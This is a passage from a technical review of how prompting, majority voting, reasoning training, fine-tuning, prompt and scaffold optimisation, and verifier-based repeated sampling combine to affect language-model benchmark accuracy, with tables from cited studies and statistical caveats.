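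The losses from voting are suspiciously large. Voting can lose that much only if the right answer comes up often but is still outvoted on many questions. The models may instead have phrased their answers, without examples to follow, in ways that the vote-counting program couldn't match. The question sets may also have differed slightly. GPT-3.5's plain-prompt score on questions without a shared context was 52.05%, which is 76 out of 146, but the paper lists 144 such questions.

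With 159 questions, an interaction has a standard error of about 8 points if the scores are independent. In Song and colleagues' results, the interactions between reasoning and voting range from −1 to +6 points, so they are compatible with overlap, synergy or neither. The larger interactions between examples and voting are harder to attribute to chance, but relying on them would require repeating the experiment with matched questions and checking how the program counted votes.

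## Using the same techniques on reasoning models

Developers make a reasoning model by training an ordinary language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes correct ones more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Afterwards, the model writes a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the user asks for one.

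This training should teach the model much of what prompts used to supply. An instruction to think step by step becomes redundant, and the model learns the task and the answer format from thousands of graded attempts instead of from worked examples.

Voting is a less clear case. Training makes a single answer more likely to be right, which leaves fewer errors for a vote to fix. But if the trained model still gets a question right only 60% of the time, a vote should help about as much as it would for an older model with the same success rate. Voting should therefore lose its value only on tests that have become easy.

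### Instructions and worked examples

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, November 2024) was probably the first systematic comparison. It tested Medprompt's components on OpenAI's o1-preview. With a plain prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. GPT-4 Turbo needed the full Medprompt stack to reach 90.2%, and running that stack cost more.

Some of this gap could come from test questions in o1-preview's training data. To check, the researchers used 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's knowledge cutoff. Plain o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%, so memorised questions can't be the main explanation. But the two models differ in other ways besides reasoning training, so neither gap measures how much that training overlaps with prompting.

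Adding the techniques to o1-preview is a better test. Five worked examples lowered its score on MedQA, whereas five random examples had raised GPT-4's by 2.2 points. Across all the benchmarks, examples sometimes helped but lowered scores on average. Nori and colleagues suggest that the examples may have confused the model. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and shuffled voting raised the score on every benchmark.

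An instruction can still change how long a reasoning model works. Researchers tested one prompt that described an emergency and asked for the quickest possible answer, and another that told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced more hidden reasoning and generally higher accuracy. Asking a reasoning model to reason for longer may therefore help even when simply asking it to reason doesn't.

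MedQA left little room to measure any of this. At 96%, o1-preview missed only about 51 of the 1,273 questions, and some questions contain errors or lack necessary information. The last few points were also expensive. By the researchers' figures, answering the whole test at October 2024 prices cost about $5 for 88% accuracy (GPT-4o with examples), $50 for 92% (GPT-4o with Medprompt) and $500 for 96% (o1-preview with five votes).

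*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, used a harder test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models, asking each question 25 times under each condition. The table shows how average accuracy changed when they replaced an instruction to answer directly with "Think step by step". It covers the six models whose averages appear in the report's summary.

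| Model | Built-in reasoning | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 points |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 points |

The instruction also made reasoning models 20% to 80% slower, typically by 10 to 20 seconds per request. It added 5 to 15 seconds, or 35% to 600%, on the ordinary models.

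Using an instruction to answer directly as the baseline widens the contrast between ordinary and reasoning models. An ordinary model that obeys it skips the short chain of thought that many such models now write by default, so "Think step by step" would probably add less if the baseline were a plain question. A reasoning model can keep its hidden reasoning even when the user asks for only the final answer, as Nori and colleagues point out for o1-preview.

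The repeated trials also give some idea of how the instruction combines with voting. If a model answers a question correctly in more than half of its 25 trials, a majority vote over them is also correct. With "Think step by step", the share of questions that o4-mini answered correctly in more than half of its trials rose by 5.6 points, while its average accuracy rose by 3.1 points. The instruction may therefore help slightly more with voting than without, although 5.6 points is only about 11 questions.

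The instruction mostly made Gemini 2.5 Flash's reliable answers less reliable. The share of questions the model got right in all 25 trials fell by 13.1 points, while its average accuracy fell by only 3.3. Voting would offset much of that loss, because the correct answer still wins the vote if the model gives it in 23 of 25 trials.

### Voting on tests that models have nearly solved

Loo argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) that voting has become wasteful. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Fifteen chains used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 samples.

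Voting added 1.6 percentage points to Gemini's score, far less than the 17.9 it added to PaLM's on GSM8K in 2022. But it removed four fifths of Gemini's errors and only about two fifths of PaLM's. The odds of a right answer rose about fivefold for Gemini and slightly more than doubled for PaLM. Someone who compares error ratios or odds would conclude that voting worked better on the newer model.

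These results depend on very few questions. If Loo ran Pro on all 500 problems, Pro's errors fell from ten to two. The Flash-Lite tests used 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is one question. Loo takes a slight dip in Flash-Lite's MATH-500 score beyond 15 samples as evidence that extra samples can do harm, but a dip that small could easily be due to chance.

Loo also had a second model read the chains and choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so a decline could come from that model's choices. Loo acknowledges that both tests may be too easy to show where voting still helps, and recommends voting only for problems that a model can't solve reliably in one attempt.

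Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested voting on newer models with 100 problems from GSM8K. Five votes raised GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 86%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 74.3%. The starting scores are hard to believe, because GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems and GPT-3 had already reached 78% on it with voting in 2022.

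A likely cause is that Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If a response contained no recognisable final answer, the marking program took the last number in it, which in an unfinished solution would usually be an intermediate result. Voting could then help just by including more finished answers. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, so the sets compared may have differed. The study therefore provides little evidence about how voting affects these models' reasoning.

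### Voting on hard tests

Voting still raises scores a lot on harder tests. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, with up to 128 answers per question. The table gives each model's average score with one answer and the score at which voting stopped helping.

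| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron 3 30B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% → 50.0% | 29.5% → 49.3% | 9.1% → 14.2% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% → 76.0% | 70.8% → 81.0% | 27.0% → 46.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 78.9% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 96.7% | 34.5% → 57.6% |
| Brumo 2025 | 71.3% → 83.3% | 81.6% → 93.2% | 42.1% → 69.8% |

Voting raised all twelve scores, half of them by more than 16 points, which is close to PaLM's gain on GSM8K. The two smallest gains were at opposite ends of the range of scores. Nemotron had little left to gain on AIME, and Ministral was right so rarely on the science problems that its correct answers were usually outvoted.

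The competition scores are less precise than they look because these contests have few problems. AIME has 30, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The models are also smaller than the leading commercial systems, which would score higher on the same tests. But other reasoning models' errors probably also vary from one attempt to the next when the questions are hard enough.

Most of the tokens go to the last part of the gain. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached three quarters of its gain with about 45,000 tokens per question, but needed 2.5 million to reach 99% of it. On the February 2026 competition, it needed 364,000 and 1.8 million. A builder would usually do better to stop at three quarters of the gain.

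Some of that computation is avoidable. Iwase and colleagues cut each chain of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again. When GPT-OSS-120B's original answer to a science problem was correct, the second ending gave the same answer 66% of the time, compared with 22% when the original was wrong. Across five models and the four tests, a vote that gave extra weight to answers repeated in the second ending achieved 99% of the ordinary vote's gain with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

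Weighted voting can also find correct answers that an ordinary vote rejects. If a question has only two possible answers, an ordinary vote with many samples succeeds when more than 50% of the samples are right. Iwase and colleagues prove that the weighted vote needs only a share above

r_wrong / (r_right + r_wrong),

where the two rates are how often wrong and right answers repeat. With rates of 22% and 66%, that is 25%.

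Some commercial systems now do a version of this internally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both released in 2025, work on several lines of reasoning in parallel and combine them into one answer. A user who votes over answers from such a mode is repeating what the system has already done, so the gain should be smaller than for the ordinary model. To find out whether a parallel mode does more than vote, a researcher would need to compare it with a vote over the ordinary model's answers, using the same number of tokens for each.

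### Does training add answers or make existing ones more likely?

How much reasoning training overlaps with repeated sampling depends partly on what the training does. It might let the model produce solutions it never could before, or it might only make the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring coverage (also called pass@k), the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage at a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all, however rarely.

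Their results include all four scores needed to compare training with sampling. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 difficult mathematics problems that weren't used in training.

| Version | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

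After 150 steps, training had raised the score for a single attempt by 14.9 points but had not raised the score for 256 attempts, an interaction of −15.7 points. By 450 steps, the interaction was −23.3 points, and the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the original model. In the report's terms, training was by then interfering with sampling, even though it had nearly tripled the score for a single attempt.

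Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models led at small k, but the original models overtook them as k rose. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19, and the original solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

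A model given 256 attempts could reach the right number by accident, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The researchers also added randomness to the trained model's sampling to make its answers as varied as the original's. It still solved fewer problems than the original at large k, so a loss of variety doesn't fully explain the gap.

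Much of the later work agrees that ordinary training can reduce coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) traces the loss to problems that the original model rarely solves. It explains that a training run with only a few attempts per problem may reinforce a wrong approach before the model produces a correct one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes the final distribution of outputs but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors much the same. This supports Yue and colleagues' view, but only for arithmetic errors.

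The main disagreement is over whether the loss shows that models learn nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that it doesn't. In a typical training run, the model attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already implies an almost 100% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Losses elsewhere could therefore hide gains on new problems.

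Chen and colleagues looked for such gains in two ways. First, they tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Then they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts. This raised coverage at 256 attempts above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

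Neither result settles the question. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable before the training. Chen and colleagues analyze this sampling noise. And when all eight attempts are wrong, the training can only make those attempts less likely, which may raise the probability of solutions that the model already had.

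Their experiments do show that the loss of coverage depends partly on how long developers train. On two difficult benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut coverage from 75.2% to 70.6%. A method that concentrates training on unsolved problems matched or beat the original model's coverage on all four benchmarks tested, though its single-attempt gains were usually a little smaller. These results all come from 7-billion-parameter models and one set of training problems.

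*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way for both sides to be partly right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 12% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. On this account, the dispute is partly about whether to call that a new ability.

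### What the dispute implies for combining training with sampling

If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, someone with a perfect verifier mainly benefits by needing fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues report that on MATH-500, a model given one standard kind of training was right in 77.5% of single attempts, while the original model got at least one of two attempts right 76.2% of the time. On the harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 39.6% and 38.5%. In this setup, the training helped about as much as one extra attempt per problem would, provided a verifier could pick out the correct answer.

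If training also makes long solutions reachable, the overlap should be smaller on long tasks. Even sampling the original model hundreds of times would then underestimate what the trained one could do. The published experiments don't show how often this happens in the largest commercial training runs, because they use small open models and much less training.

Most users don't have a perfect verifier, and without one, training and sampling can overlap much less. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With 256 samples, a perfect verifier will almost certainly find the right answer, but a vote will choose the wrong one. If training raises the right answer's share to 50%, it adds almost nothing to the result with a verifier, but it changes the result of the vote from wrong to right.

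Some of the gain from reasoning training may come from better presentation of answers. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the original models no worked examples, which would have shown them how to format an answer. Chen and colleagues found that the original model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any of a response's marked answer boxes. They think part of the early gain from training was better instruction following and clearer answers. Worked examples could have produced some of that gain, so a fair estimate of what reasoning training adds should compare the trained model with the original model given a good prompt.

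## Adding fine-tuning to prompts, voting and tools

Like reasoning training, fine-tuning can make a prompt redundant by teaching the model the behavior the prompt was meant to produce. But a prompt is still useful when the training supplies something else. For example, a model trained on chemistry papers learns facts that wouldn't fit in a prompt, but users still need a prompt to state the constraints of a particular job. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes a similar split between what fine-tuning and prompts provide.

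Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, found both cases in one agent, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions with a search tool. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model and kept its scaffold unchanged. In another, they kept the model unchanged while Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the scaffold, including the prompts, the handling of search results and the limit on turns. Either change alone fixed the answer format, which was correct in at least 97% of responses at its peak.

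The two changes affected the rest of the task differently. Rewriting the scaffold raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while fine-tuning raised it only modestly. Once the agent had such a document, the fine-tuned model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for the original model in the new scaffold. The gains in formatting should therefore overlap, while the gains in searching and reading should reinforce each other because they affect successive steps.

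### Minerva with and without voting

Minerva, the version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, is an early example of fine-tuning combined with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, vote | GSM8K: PaLM | Minerva | Minerva, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
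| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

The missing score is PaLM with voting. For the largest model on GSM8K, it comes from the self-consistency study by Wang and colleagues, which completes a two-by-two comparison:

| GSM8K, 540 billion parameters | One answer | Vote over 40 answers | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 points |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 78.5% | 19.7 points |

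The conditions match fairly well. Both studies used the same worked examples, greedy decoding for the single answer and 40 samples for the vote. They differed slightly in how they sampled and marked answers. PaLM's single-answer score varies a little between sources, and using the 56.9% reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* would raise the interaction by 0.4 points.

Voting and fine-tuning had a slight synergy, whether measured in percentage points or in odds. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy by 17.9 points (from 56.5% to 74.4%) and Minerva's by 19.7 points (from 58.8% to 78.5%), so the interaction is 1.8 points. Voting multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.24 for PaLM and 2.56 for Minerva, so its effect on the odds was 1.14 times as large after fine-tuning.

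GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the interaction between fine-tuning and voting has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the four scores are independent. Fine-tuning added only 2.3 points without voting. Even if it had added nothing with voting, the overlap would have been less than one standard error. The comparison therefore shows that voting still worked well on Minerva, but it can't establish synergy or rule out overlap. The 62-billion-parameter models would allow a better test, because fine-tuning added 19.4 points at that size, but the test would need a voting score for the PaLM model. The largest Minerva may have gained so little because it trained on only 26 billion tokens, compared with 109 billion for the middle-sized one.

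These 2022 results are now out of date. *ClusterFewshot* (Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scores 85.6% on GSM8K with automatically chosen examples and no voting. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and its effect on voting depends on how difficult the test is.

### AlphaCode and WebGPT

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a cumulative ablation of six techniques on a 1-billion-parameter model. With 1,000 samples per problem, the share of programming problems solved changed as follows:

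| Techniques in use | Problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | |
| 1 | 6.6% | −0.1 points |
| 2 | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| 3 | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| 4 | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| 5 | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| 6 | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Several of these methods change how the model is trained, although Davidson and colleagues list them as ways of choosing which solutions to submit. Value conditioning, for example, labels each training solution as correct or incorrect so that the model can learn from wrong solutions without being misled by them.

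The six techniques together raised the score by 5.5 points, nearly doubling it. The drop from 7.7% to 6.8% shows interference at that point in the sequence, but not that the third technique harms the full system. The fourth technique's 3.8-point gain might depend on the third, or might have been larger without it. Testing the full system without the third technique would show whether removing it helps. The series also can't show overlap, which is true of any cumulative ablation. The results may depend on the number of samples, since a method for choosing among candidates could be more useful when there are more of them.

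*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) combines fine-tuning, a tool and selection. The model learned to browse from human demonstrations, and its best results came from *best-of-n* selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one that a verifier trained to predict human preferences scores highest. Human judges preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

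Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG above 13 for WebGPT without selection on a question-answering benchmark, and they report larger gains with selection, so selection helped a model that could already browse. Researchers would also need to test selection on GPT-3 without a browser to find out whether the two gains overlap. That comparison would be awkward because judges checked WebGPT's answers against the references it collected while browsing. Developers have since moved on to using reinforcement learning to train models to search and run code.

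### Optimising prompts and weights together

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested prompt optimization and fine-tuning separately and together. Their method, BetterTogether, alternates between the two. The prompt step (P) collects the system's successful runs on training questions, tries different sets of them as worked examples, and keeps the set that scores best on separate validation questions. The weight step (W) fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs.

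The researchers tested three small models on HotPotQA, GSM8K and Iris, which involves identifying flowers from their measurements. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Neither | P | W | P, P | W, W | P, W | W, P | P, W, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotPotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 33.0 | **37.6** |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 47.3 | **48.3** | 46.8 |
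| Mistral-7B, Iris | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 38.0 | 30.7 | **66.7** | 52.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, HotPotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.6 | 13.0 | 32.7 | 34.2 | **34.8** |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 24.1 | **27.3** | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Iris | 0.0 | 56.7 | – | 64.0 | – | 26.7 | – | **65.3** |
| Llama-3-8B, HotPotQA | 31.6 | **46.9** | 34.8 | 46.5 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
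| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 44.1 | 77.6 | **78.9** | 77.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Iris | 48.0 | 79.3 | 37.3 | **82.0** | 39.3 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The dashes mark cases where the model had too few successful runs to train on.

A joint strategy scored highest in seven of the nine rows. On average, the best joint strategy beat the best strategy using only prompts or only weights by 1.6 points, and the difference ranged from −2.7 to +7.4. But no single order won consistently, and a builder has to choose one. The full P, W, P sequence scored 1.0 point higher on average than one prompt step but 0.2 points lower than two. Without Iris, whose test set has only 50 flowers, it beat two prompt steps by about one point.

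On Iris, fine-tuning straight after prompt optimisation cut Mistral's score from 57.3% to 30.7% and Llama-3's from 79.3% to 44.0%. This may be partly because Soylu and colleagues replaced the optimised prompts with plain ones in the training data, so the models were trained to answer without the examples. Another round of prompt optimisation recovered most or all of the loss.

Bar Haim and colleagues repeated the prompt-only and joint strategies on newer small models. These are their results with the same prompt optimiser:

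| Model and test | P | P, P | P, W | W, P | P, W, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.5 | **87.2** | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotPotQA | **46.0** | 43.7 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Iris | 78.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 80.0 | **84.7** |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 | **78.4** |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotPotQA | 37.0 | **40.7** | 38.3 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Iris | **69.3** | 68.0 | 68.7 | **69.3** | 66.7 |

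They also tried two other prompt optimisers, for 18 comparisons in all. The best joint strategy beat the best prompt-only strategy in five, tied in two and lost in eleven, even though there were three joint strategies to pick from and only two prompt-only ones. The joint strategy was also slower. For Qwen on GSM8K with the original optimiser, P, W, P took 78 minutes and scored 82.1%, while two prompt steps took 40 minutes and scored 86.1%. Fine-tuning a competent model on its own correct answers probably doesn't teach it much.

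### Using reinforcement learning for the weights

Joint optimisation has done better with reinforcement learning, which learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), Ziems, Soylu and colleagues first optimised the prompts, then trained the weights with those prompts fixed. The tasks were classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77), getting help from an outside model without revealing private details (PAPILLON), and finding evidence for claims across several Wikipedia articles (HoVer).

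| Task and model | Neither | Prompts | Weights | Both | Both minus the better single method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Banking77, Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| PAPILLON, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| PAPILLON, Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
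| HoVer, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.9 | +4.2 |
| HoVer, Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | +0.5 | −8.2 |
| **Average** | **66.3** | **70.0** | **71.2** | **73.4** | **+1.5** | **−1.5** |

On average, using both methods scored 2.2 points higher than training the weights alone and 3.4 points higher than optimising the prompts alone. Compared with the better single method for each task and model, the advantage was only 1.5 points. Optimising the prompts alone gained 3.7 points and training the weights alone gained 4.9. If these gains were fully additive, the combined gain would have been 8.6 points, but it was 7.1, so they overlapped modestly. The interactions in individual rows are much less certain, because some scores have a reported spread of up to 5.6 points either side over three random seeds.

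An example from HoVer suggests why the gains overlap there. To check a claim about two actors in a web series, the original system searched with a full question and found none of the three relevant articles. With optimised prompts, it used a short keyword query and found two. After reinforcement learning, it used a more specific keyword query and found all three. Both methods had corrected the same tendency to write queries that suited the search engine poorly.

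Training the weights took an average of 18.7 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors, while optimising the prompts took 1.4 hours on one. Optimising the prompts before training the weights therefore adds less than 4% to the computation. If the prompts have already been optimised, gaining another 3.4 points by training the weights takes about 27 times as much computation as the prompts did. Improving the training method may raise scores more than either. On HoVer, a later version of the reinforcement learning took Qwen3-8B to 75.3 without prompt optimisation, compared with the 71.5 it had reached with both methods.

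Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternate between the two throughout training. Every six training steps, their system revises a set of prompts to suit the current model. The researchers fitted curves to accuracy during training to estimate where each method would level off:

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | With evolving prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
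| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 4.4 points |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | about 3 points |
| HoVer (hard version) | 17.3% | 25.0% | 7.7 points |

These ceilings are partly extrapolated, so the differences between them are less certain than differences between measured scores. The study also gives some evidence that prompts can replace some training. At equal accuracy, the jointly trained model's output probabilities had changed up to 70% less from those of the original model. The prompts presumably held information that reinforcement learning alone would have stored in the weights.

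### Optimising the whole scaffold

Kim and colleagues alternated fine-tuning with a search for a better scaffold. They also tested a version that could change only the prompts and weights.

| Task | Weights only | Scaffold only | Prompts and weights | Scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 38.3% | 38.3% | 35.3% | 48.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.4% | 0.4% | 17.9% | 24.8% |
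| Chess puzzles | 22.2% | 19.8% | 25.7% | 29.8% |

Optimising the scaffold and weights together beat the better single method by 8 to 10 points. Kim and colleagues don't report scores for the original agents, but the mathematics score must have been about zero, because the marking program couldn't find a final answer in any of the responses. In mathematics, the combination scored 24.8, fine-tuning alone 15.4 and changing the scaffold alone 0.4, so the interaction is 24.8 − 15.4 − 0.4 + 0, or about 9 points of synergy. About 96% of the original model's responses reached the length limit, and changing the scaffold alone barely helped. After a little fine-tuning, the model wrote shorter solutions, and scaffold changes began to help.

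These scores are probably somewhat high, because the researchers reported each method's best result on the test questions. The mathematics test also has only 60 problems. The gain from combining the two kinds of optimisation depended heavily on how often the researchers switched between them. Five fixed schedules scored between 16.7% and 28.3% in mathematics, so the gain over fine-tuning alone ranged from 1 to 13 points.

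Finishing all the fine-tuning before the scaffold search gave 15.6% in mathematics, almost the same as fine-tuning alone, and 43.0% on the search questions, 4.7 points above the better single method. Kim and colleagues think that long training fits the model too closely to a scaffold that will later change. A builder who fine-tunes a model once and then redesigns its scaffold can expect gains closer to these than to the 8 to 10 points from alternating between fine-tuning and scaffold search.

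## Pairs in which one technique makes another work

The techniques in some pairs depend on each other even more than fine-tuning and scaffold changes did in Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment, because each lacks something that only the other provides.

### Repeated sampling with a verifier

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Drawing 20 samples and submitting one at random still succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect verifier doesn't help with a single sample, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves no other to submit. With 20 samples and the verifier, the system succeeds whenever at least one sample is right, which has probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

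| | Random pick | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10% | 10% |
| 20 samples | 10% | 87.8% |

The interaction is 77.8 points. Neither technique produces a gain on its own, so the predicted result for the pair is 10% on every scale, and the actual result counts as synergy on all of them.

On a real test, coverage also depends on how the model's chance of success varies between problems. If the chance is 20% on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 10%, but 20 samples per problem cover only 49.4% of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues use this variation to forecast how coverage grows, with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation than measuring it directly.

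In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. However, the same unit tests both picked out the successful attempts and scored them, so a developer without those tests would do worse.

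Without a reliable verifier, most of the extra coverage doesn't turn into correct final answers. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples each and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers using a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over that range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one more problem. The reward model wasn't accurate enough to identify the rare right answers that a vote misses.

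Some of the coverage may also come from lucky guesses. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) showed that listing the most common answers in a benchmark's training set can beat repeated sampling. But Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that more than 90% were sound, so a better verifier would often have had valid reasoning to recognise.

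### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what sampling can achieve. Suppose the system submits the first answer that the verifier accepts. If each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones, then accuracy with unlimited samples is

p / (p + (1 − p)ε).

With p at 10%, even a fairly small error rate is costly:

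| Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with 20 samples | Accuracy with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| 5% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| 10% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Harder problems suffer more. If p is 1% and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, unlimited sampling reaches only 16.8%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, and some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. With a penalty for submitting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and it was zero for a weak model when the penalty was high.

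*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also finds that the problems which need the most samples have the highest share of wrong answers among those accepted. Human experts confirmed this by rechecking accepted answers, while language-model judges underestimated the error rate. This is a drawback of large sampling budgets, since the extra samples are meant to solve these same problems.

Rejecting correct answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones, because the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer. Such rejections are still common. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct.

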